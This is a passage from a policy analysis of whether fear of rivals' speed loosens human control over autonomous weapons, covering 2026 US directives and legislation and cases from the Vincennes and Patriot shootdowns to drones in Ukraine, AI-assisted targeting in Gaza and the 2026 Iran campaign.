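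In the terms of the earlier game, Hegseth claimed that L, the loss from being slower, is greater than c, the harm from accidents. He gave no figure or example for either. Even if he was right, that is not enough to decide whether to loosen a control. L was also greater than c in the earlier example, and a state still did better to keep human control if it thought its rival was unlikely enough to delegate. The decision depends on an estimate of what the rival will do, but Hegseth gave no estimate and named no foreign country.

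Hegseth did order changes that affect controls. He listed testing, certification and software security approvals among the "blockers" to remove, and he told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Because Directive 3000.09 is department policy, the board seems able to waive the senior reviews it requires. But Hegseth never mentioned the directive, which already has its own waiver for urgent military need. A list of the requirements the board has waived would be much better evidence than its formal powers.

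Hegseth also wanted the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. The deadline limits testing without changing the testing rules. Unless a vendor provides a model early, a six-week evaluation will finish after troops have started using it. Program leaders must report their deployment speed every month, and funding will depend largely on usage and effect on missions. Hegseth set no measure for malfunctions. A manager who delays a release to investigate a fault will look worse on speed and get no credit under the strategy for finding it.

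Hegseth wrote that the US military must "build on its lead over our adversaries", a lead he dated to Trump's first term. His concern matches the second fear described at the start, the fear of losing a lead, but that fear is hard to reconcile with the order to hurry. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, an informed leader cuts safety only when its lead is narrow. Either Hegseth thought the lead was narrow, which he did not write, or much of the urgency had another source.

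Most of the strategy concerns adoption tempo. Of its seven "Pace-Setting Projects", one gives three million civilian and military staff access to AI models, one automates office work, and one aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Two are closer to the use of force. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technologists to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Agent Network develops software for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Software that speeds up those steps raises decision tempo and could leave approving officers less time per target. The unclassified text contains nothing about who must approve an attack, but the strategy also has a classified annex.

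### A doctrine that anticipates looser control

The US military's joint targeting doctrine, its guidance on how commanders choose targets, links a rival's progress to human control more directly. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it in June. Current rules require humans to initiate actions. The new edition raises the possibility of moving to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, according to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The reason given is that the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI might require the military to use fully autonomous systems.

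In the vocabulary used here, that would move a person from in the loop to on the loop. Unlike Hegseth's strategy and the 2023 directive, the document pairs a belief about rivals with a change in control that the belief might justify. But the change is only a future possibility. The current rule stays, and commanders got no new permission. Robert Work had raised much the same possibility in remarks as an official in 2016. Ten years later it was in doctrine, which carries more weight because staffs plan and train from it.

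The Joint Staff's spokesperson gave reporters a different explanation, that the revision resulted from several years of comprehensive study and drew on lessons from a range of situations. Both explanations could be true. An office revising a long document for other reasons may still include a paragraph on adversaries, and only the drafts would show whether the concern about adversaries came before the decision to revise.

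The wording had also become stronger by the time it reached Russian readers. The headline of Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) means that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars. Life.ru receives money from the Russian government, though Russian planners presumably have better sources than its headlines. Still, this is an early stage of the spiral that Jervis described, because American officers write that rivals' progress may force them to rely on machines, and the rivals' press reports that they have already decided to.

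### The presidential memorandum and the overdue directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. He began by complaining that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors had kept fielding AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

In January, Hegseth argued that being slow was worse than having accidents. In June, Trump added that rivals were already delegating. Trump's claim differs from Hegseth's because a rival that uses little oversight is not necessarily faster, and its weapons may be less reliable. But in the game, believing that a rival uses little oversight raises p, the chance that the rival delegates. Together the two statements make most of the argument for loosening control. Neither man cited evidence or named a country.

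Trump's requirements were less one-sided than his preamble. He required the national security agencies to use only AI that is reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable". He also called for standard testing methods within 120 days and plans for a range for testing AI for national security uses. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop meets that definition, which does not require anyone to approve an attack beforehand. For a swarm or a missile-defense gun, the corrective action may come after the first shots.

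The order also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. A framework issued with that memorandum had barred agencies from removing a human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The rescission removed one written version of that rule but did not by itself end the requirement for human involvement, because the Pentagon had separately made the same commitment in 2022.

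Trump gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year afterward. Just Security still described the revision as pending in late July. In early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new edition. The department may have issued one without publishing it, though it made the 2012 and 2023 editions public. The 2023 edition remains the latest public version, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the revision loosens anything.

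The law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. A defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This was wrong, because the existing rule does not require a person to approve every attack. If the department wrote the official's version into the new edition, the rule would become stricter.

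Senator Gallego's letter about the rewrite raised a risk that the usual case for speed leaves out. He thought a rival might deliberately trick hastily fielded weapons into killing American troops or civilians in an allied country, and that the ally might then restrict American use of its bases and airspace. In June 2026 Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. If he is right, a more capable rival is a reason for more testing as well as more speed, because it can make accidents more damaging.

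### Chinese and Russian positions

China and Russia both accept human control of weapons in their official statements, but those statements bind them very little. At United Nations talks in Geneva in April 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its working paper listed five basic characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention from start to finish, nobody can stop them after launch, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon that can be stopped after launch, and few armies would want a weapon they could not stop. Xi Jinping also agreed with Biden in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

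Russia has said at the same talks that people should keep control of weapons but that each state should decide how, and it opposes a new treaty. Neither China nor Russia has published a rule on approving autonomous weapons as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have no Chinese or Russian text to compare with the Pentagon's table of changes.

Chinese military writers describe a progression from mechanized to "informatized" to "intelligentized" war, the last of which uses AI throughout sensors, command and weapons. China's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Elsa Kania, an American analyst, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese military scholars expected combat to eventually become too fast for human thought to keep up. American officials make a very similar claim about the speed of decisions in combat, but Hegseth's strategy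 is mainly about how quickly the department adopts new models.

China's 2019 white paper is also more open about weakness than anything Hegseth or Trump signed. It says the Chinese armed forces "still lag far behind the world's leading militaries", warns of technological surprise, and accuses the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority. This is an official statement that China believes its rivals are adopting new technology faster. No published Chinese rule shows that this belief loosened human control. Some Chinese experts, studied by Bresnick, drew the opposite lesson and doubted that AI was ready for use in command. Russian leaders have talked more about the rewards of leading in AI than about American speed. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world".

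Trump's claim that competitors have little regard for oversight remains unproved. The official statements of China and Russia contradict it, but governments can make such statements without changing what they do, and the Chinese definition would permit a great deal of autonomy. Evidence of what these countries do in practice would have to come from intelligence. In his order, Trump told the director of national intelligence to give priority to collecting information on foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten the United States. The administration may already have had good evidence and wanted more, but its published case for the claim is a single sentence.

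### A new command and a slow bureaucracy

Later in 2026 the Pentagon reorganized its drone forces, and officials gave cost and slow purchasing as the main reasons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Its planners named their effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, as a comparison to cheap weapons beating expensive ones.

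A Pentagon memorandum of November 30 gave planners until January 7, 2027, to nominate a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command and until October 1 to have it ready for initial operations. The planners described its mission as building cheap unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Winning the cost exchange means making an enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs. This concern with cost pushes states toward autonomy regardless of how fast a rival is moving.

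The command needs new authority from Congress, but the planners wrote that if Congress did not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Those authorities concern buying equipment and organizing people, and the memorandum does not change who approves an attack. It creates a headquarters whose budget and standing depend on autonomous weapons. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each military service will also set up its own component command. In the 1950s the service with the most to gain from a missile gap gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and officers of this command may have a similar incentive if they are asked in the 2030s how fast Chinese drones are.

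Officials conflated two kinds of speed when they discussed counter-drone weapons. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force defended a new directive by saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). This compares a drone attack that unfolds in seconds with a bureaucratic process that takes months. Buying interceptors sooner would help a base defend itself, but it would not settle whether the crew may fire without approval.

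In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also criticized the "lagging pace" at which the military acquired new technology, and listed China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries. It recommended about $92 billion more than the president's discretionary request, for munitions, drones, counter-drone weapons and other needs. The committee blamed production capacity, slow buying and training that had not caught up with recent wars. At least in its summary of the threat, it did not complain that human approval slowed the military down.

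### Congress and the officers

While the administration was pushing for speed, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted for more explicit human control. Its draft of the annual defense authorization bill, finished on June 10, 2026, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes how the committee tried to make this vague language specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

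That last requirement would make it easier to tell when human control loosened in practice, because investigators could use a log of target selection, together with the database of failures and near misses that the committee also wanted, to see when machines began choosing more of the targets. The bill would also make the existing senior review a requirement of law rather than policy. If Congress enacted that provision, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the review, because it cannot waive statutory requirements.

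The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and, according to its own summary, supported a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The draft's strictest limit would forbid AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, to ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision on human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

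It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. The House version would direct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but it leaves the details to the department. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had not moved past the committee stage, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers usually settle such differences late in the year, and they could easily choose the looser wording.

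Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy would be out of date in six months and that lawmakers had to consider "what the adversaries are doing" because the United States must be able to respond. He was giving a reason to keep rules flexible, which does not necessarily mean he wanted to remove people from decisions. Most of the bill's provisions on autonomy came from Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text.

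Senior officers have insisted on human decisions most firmly where nuclear weapons are involved. General Anthony Cotton, who headed US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help commanders understand a situation faster but must never make nuclear decisions for them. An Air Force general said much the same about the B-21 bomber in 2016. Their agreement under different presidents suggests a settled professional view. For conventional weapons, the public assurances are vaguer. The defense official who spoke to NOTUS promised a human in the loop only for "critical operational decisions", and the department decides which decisions are critical.

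### Vendors, staffing and party politics

The sharpest dispute about limits on military AI in 2026 was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive measures. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld one such designation in September.

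The dispute followed from Hegseth's January strategy, in which he ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. He wrote that the military must use models free of policies that limit lawful applications, and did not cite a rival's speed as a reason. The same passage attacked diversity programs and "utopian idealism". In his June order, Trump added the practical reason that no company should be able to disable or alter a system that troops depend on. He also directed agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says most observers took that clause as a response to Anthropic.

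Removing a vendor's restriction does not by itself reduce human approval of attacks, because the department's own rules still apply. But those rules are then the only barrier, and the department can rewrite them. Many companies push for autonomy because they sell it, but in this dispute the vendor wanted to keep a limit that the department wanted removed.

Controls can also weaken because nobody is there to apply them. According to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), which draws on a report by Congress's auditors, the Pentagon office assigned in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Liang notes that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would also cut the office that runs independent weapons tests by two-thirds. The Senate committee wants that same office to check autonomous weapons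 under realistic conditions. Empty posts and smaller budgets reduce the time for review, so they count as loosening, but a belief about China would be a strange explanation for them. Officials who feared only a slow process could have shortened the queue by hiring more reviewers, without weakening the review.

The table sets out the stated reasons beside the changes.

| Document or decision | What it changed | Main reasons officials gave | Kind of speed |
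|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | Tightened some rules, widened an exemption | Technology, department structure, security environment | Unstated |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | Waivers for non-statutory rules, 30-day model deadline, "any lawful use" | Keep a lead; remove bureaucracy | Mostly adoption |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | No immediate change reported; foresees AI initiating actions | Speed of war and rivals' progress; years of review | Engagement and decision |
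| Presidential memorandum (June 2026) | Ordered a new directive; rescinded Biden's memorandum | Earlier bureaucracy; rivals' weak oversight | Adoption |
| Autonomous Warfare Command (announced September 2026) | New headquarters and buying powers | Cost and slow adoption | Adoption |

In most rows, governments cite rivals as a reason to move quickly, but the changes officials ordered in 2026 affect buying, testing and contracts. The doctrine directly links a rival's progress to who initiates an attack, but it does not change the current rule. None of the published texts removes a person from a decision that a person made before.

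Domestic politics explains the timing of the January and June documents at least as well as fear of a rival does. Officials cited no new intelligence estimate in either document and attacked earlier policy in both. But politics is also an incomplete explanation, because Biden's Pentagon widened the exemption for defensive weapons in 2023 and Republicans voted for human-judgment rules in 2026. A change of president could have produced the orders to hurry regardless of what China was doing, and the belief about China could have made those orders easier to defend. To separate the effects of politics and fear, researchers would need the intelligence assessments that officials read before they signed.

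## Why humans were given less time or say in combat

In several wars, crews and analysts have had less time to decide, or less say in the decision, than the written rules suggest. A belief that a rival was faster could have caused this, but so could an incoming missile, a jammed radio or a commander who wanted more targets. A missile or a jammed radio limits what people can do regardless of what their government believes about the rival's speed, and the limit eases once the missile lands or the radio link returns.

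### The arithmetic of an incoming missile

A crew's decision time is the distance at which it first detects a missile, divided by the missile's speed, minus the time its equipment needs to identify the missile and get an interceptor to it. The Earth's curvature limits the distance at which a ship's radar can detect a missile flying just above the waves to roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights in meters of the radar and the missile. With the radar at 16 meters and the missile at 4, that is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or 24.7 kilometers.

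Suppose the missile flies at 300 meters a second, a little below the speed of sound, and will reach the ship in 82 seconds. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the equipment takes 15 seconds to detect and track it, that the crew wants to destroy it at least 3 kilometers out (10 seconds from impact), and that an interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there. A person then has 82 − 15 − 10 − 5 = 52 seconds to decide. If the missile flies at 900 meters a second, the person has 27 − 15 − 3 − 5 = 4 seconds. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time to decide to one-thirteenth, because the equipment still needs 20 seconds.

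Several missiles at once have a similar effect. An officer who needs ten seconds to judge each one can judge five slow missiles in 52 seconds, but will not have time for a sixth.

Fast missiles leave crews little time to respond, which is why the Navy's Aegis system, which links the radar, computers and missiles of its cruisers and destroyers, has several modes. In the most automatic, the ship fires at anything that matches criteria the crew set beforehand, unless someone stops it. The Army's Patriot, a truck-mounted system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, also has an automatic mode. People still exercise judgment, but they do it earlier, when they write the criteria and choose the mode. A navy must believe that the enemy has fast missiles, but tests and radars can measure a missile's speed, and a fast missile leaves the crew just as little time whether or not it uses AI.

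A crew can also gain time without handing the decision to a machine. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters could detect the same low-flying missile from about 234 kilometers away, giving the crew 13 minutes of warning if the missile were slow.

### The Vincennes

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and the crew never fired back. American commanders then revised the rules for ships in the Gulf to stress a captain's duty to defend his ship against an aircraft that seemed about to attack. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard.

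Aegis correctly tracked the airliner climbing steadily at a normal airliner speed. The crew labeled it an F-14 fighter, probably because a sailor's equipment had picked up a military transponder signal from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and the Iranian air force shared. Crew members then called out that the plane was descending and speeding up, contrary to the ship's own data. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat.

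Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an officer had to read it from a smaller display and call it out. Fogarty recommended changing the displays, and the Navy later paid for years of research into how teams make decisions under stress.

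People mistakenly approved this attack even though correct data was available. The automatic mode was not involved, but it might not have saved the airliner either, because an automatic rule depends on the same identification the crew got wrong. Rogers did feel short of time, and the memory of the Stark made waiting seem dangerous. His fear of being too slow came from that recent loss and had nothing to do with Iranian computers.

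### Patriot in 2003

Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen during the invasion of Iraq. On March 23, 2003, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the first case, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the classification criteria were too broad. The aircraft's identification signal also failed to register, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to compare its picture of the airspace with those of other units. Its crew believed that a missile was diving at them and fired in self-defense.

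In the second case, the software misidentified the Hornet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army ran Patriot largely automatically and had trained its operators to trust the software. That protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, and Patriot engaged nine. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the software perhaps millions of chances to misidentify friendly aircraft. If it made a dangerous mistake once in a million observations, a war of that size would still produce several. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement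 and control.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews afterward, argued that automation had turned operators into monitors who had little to do until they had to overrule the machine. People are bad at that job, and training them to trust the machine makes them worse at it.

Among the older cases, Patriot in 2003 comes closest to supporting the claim that fear of a faster enemy loosens human control. The Army had set up its batteries for much heavier missile raids than the ones that came, so its expectations about the enemy, as well as the missiles in the air, affected how much the crews could decide. But it had built the automatic mode long before, because incoming missiles leave crews little time to react, and no inquiry found that anyone had loosened a rule because they believed Iraq was getting faster.

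### Jamming in Ukraine

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio while watching the drone's video. The link tends to fail just before impact, when the drone drops low and the ground blocks the signal, or when it comes within range of a jammer near the target. Drone makers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works and a processor on the drone follows that image for the last few hundred meters or more. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this would be a semi-autonomous weapon. The pilot loses the chance to call off the attack after the link breaks.

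Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones a unit needs for each hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than two.

Whether drones in Ukraine choose their own targets is much less certain. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drones had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. Saker had a commercial interest in the claim, and video alone could not confirm it. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Futuristic Targeting is Already Here* describes mixed results in the contest between the Scout and Russia's Lancet drone.

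Some manufacturers are sceptical of automatic targeting. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that it catches "less than half of the targets", because troops and vehicles are camouflaged. According to American figures published in 2024, the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old for software that changes this fast, but they help explain why a drone maker in a war for survival would still want a person to pick the target.

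The best evidence that the two armies are automating because of jamming is that they have also adopted another solution to it. Since 2024 both have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable. The cable carries video and commands, and radio jammers cannot block it. It adds weight and limits range, but the pilot keeps control until impact, so it would not help if the armies' main fear were that human pilots are too slow.

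### Target lists in Gaza

The Israeli military used software in Gaza that raised the number of targets its analysts identified in 10 days from 10 to 100. The Cipher Brief, citing the *Jerusalem Post*, reports that AI helped build a bank of targets, and that Israel struck more than 11,000 of them between October 7 and November 2, 2023, or about 400 a day.

The most detailed account of how people reviewed such recommendations came from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. Six anonymous intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that rated how likely a resident of Gaza was to belong to an armed group. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and that the army knew that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. At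 that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

The Israeli military denied the central charge, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts describe a person approving each strike, but they differ on what the approval involved. Only records of review times and rejections could settle that, and Israel has not published any.

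Hamas had no targeting software for Israel to compete with. The officers described pressure from their superiors to supply more targets, and the software let them meet it. The Israeli military had also worried for years about running out of targets early in a war with Gaza, and neither account involves a faster enemy.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. American forces used the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors into one picture. At a Palantir conference in March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explained that Maven also matched targets with the units best placed to strike them and generated options for the attack (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the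 War on Iran*). Anthropic's Claude models supplied part of the system. Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

By March 11 American forces had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. People familiar with the system told the Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026) that pairing Maven with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations and reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command (Centcom), said AI cut processes from hours or days to seconds and let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

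Cooper was describing an advantage rather than fear of a faster enemy, since his forces were the faster side and wanted to stay so far ahead that Iran could not respond. Jervis's theory does offer a reason for haste against mobile missile launchers, because one that survives the first day can fire on the second. That reason does not apply to buildings, which cannot move.

### What is known about the Minab school

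On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, a local prosecutor lowered Iran's official toll to 156.

The evidence that American forces fired the missiles is strong. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry reached that conclusion within two weeks, and video appeared to show a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has, hitting a building beside the school. Cooper later testified that the attack "correlated" with an American strike on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. As of early July, the administration had not accepted blame or released the findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). Trump said that month that he did not think a conclusive report was possible.

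The building was on an American target list. It had once belonged to the naval base, but satellite images show that Iran had walled it off and given it separate entrances by early 2016, and the school had a website for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). The military's databases still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. One reason may be that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target database, had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea than to Iran's navy (New York Times, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*).

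Reporters have given three accounts of why nobody caught the error. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign, that human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images. The Los Angeles Times later reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note went unseen because the relevant systems did not share data. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly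 to the strike.

All three could be true, but they call for different remedies. Better image analysis would have helped if nobody saw the change, and linked databases would have helped if nobody read the note. Neither would have helped if commanders had the warning and went ahead anyway.

No public evidence shows that AI selected the school. Albergotti's sources described the base as a deliberate target, meaning planners had chosen it in advance from a list built up over decades, whereas AI mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. It remains unknown whether Maven ranked this target, supplied its coordinates or showed it to a commander on the day. The Post reported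 that Maven did all three for targets in the campaign generally, but a former senior defense official cautioned the paper against assuming that it had done so here.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI could have contributed without creating the bad intelligence, because it carried that intelligence into decisions at great speed and left fewer chances to verify it. This is plausible, and three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received a fresh review because of the campaign's speed and scale. But a military in a hurry can skip a review without any software, as the reported bypassing of the database warnings suggests. To show that AI made the difference, an investigator would need to know whether, without Maven, the planners would have struck fewer sites that morning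 or checked this one.

Software might have prevented the strike. Human reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, and if they see an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for this comparison.

The United States and Israel were partly responsible for the time pressure, because they chose the day the war began. The base at Minab would still have been there a week later. Spending half an hour rechecking each of the 5,500 targets would have taken 2,750 hours, or about 29 analysts working eight-hour days for the twelve days. The half-hour is an invented standard, and trained analysts are scarce, but the attackers had far more time than the four seconds in the missile example. The Pentagon has not published how long its reviewers spent.

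Centcom afterward tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike, partly by using more AI. Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct the official databases, which contained the Minab error.

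In an older strike, during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Here too a person made the decision, within minutes, but nobody would have been looking at the vehicle without the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that two farm workers died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim that he and his friends were civilians.

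Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cooper's assurance that humans always decide does not answer them, because they were questioning the quality of decisions made by people prone to automation bias.

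### Sorting the cases

| Case | Main pressure | Part played by an enemy's speed | Who approved the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Incoming fire, as the crew believed | Fear of a fast aircraft, after the loss on the Stark | The captain |
| Patriot, 2003 | Incoming fire, and preparation for heavy raids | Fast missiles, fewer than expected | The crew for the Tornado; for the Hornet, apparently nobody |
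| Drones in Ukraine | Lost communications | Little sign of it | A pilot, before the link fails; attacks without one are unconfirmed |
| Gaza, 2023 | Desire for volume | None | An officer, by one account in about 20 seconds |
| Iran, 2026 | Desire for volume and a quick start | None; the United States was faster | Commanders |

Fear that the enemy's *machines* decide faster explains none of these cases. The clearest official statement of that fear is still the 2026 targeting doctrine, which treats looser control as a future possibility. The pressures that did cut human time or say had specific fixes, none of which requires a government to change its opinion of a rival. These were earlier warning for incoming fire, a cable to counter jamming, and more reviewers or fewer targets where commanders wanted a high volume of targets.

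These wars are a lopsided sample, though. The United States and Israel fought opponents who could not match their targeting software, so they had no reason to fear being slower. Ukraine and Russia are much more evenly matched and copy each other's drones quickly, so the fear is most likely to arise in their war. So far, the evidence from that war is mostly about jamming, and much of it comes from companies that sell the drones.

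## What experiments, surveys and war games found

In combat, beliefs about the enemy coincide with missile attacks, jamming and demands from superiors, so it is hard to tell which of them led to a change in human control. Experimenters can isolate the effect of a belief by telling one group that a rival has autonomous weapons, telling a similar group nothing, and comparing their answers. When researchers mentioned a rival to the American public, support for the weapons rose. Two experiments on military officers and experienced national security staff found no such effect.

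### Polls that mention a rival

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz later asked a version of her question with no added information and got 48 percent opposed, 38 percent in favor and 15 percent unsure. Support rose when he gave other respondents a reason to want the weapons, such as protecting American troops. It also rose when respondents heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology. People's moral qualms then "go away", he told students in a lecture covered by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

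Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz's respondents heard that autonomous weapons might be necessary or effective, but never that they might malfunction or kill civilians. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He said he left out a condition in which they were worse because Carpenter's survey had already shown that people opposed them, and he was testing how much opinion depends on the way leaders present an issue.

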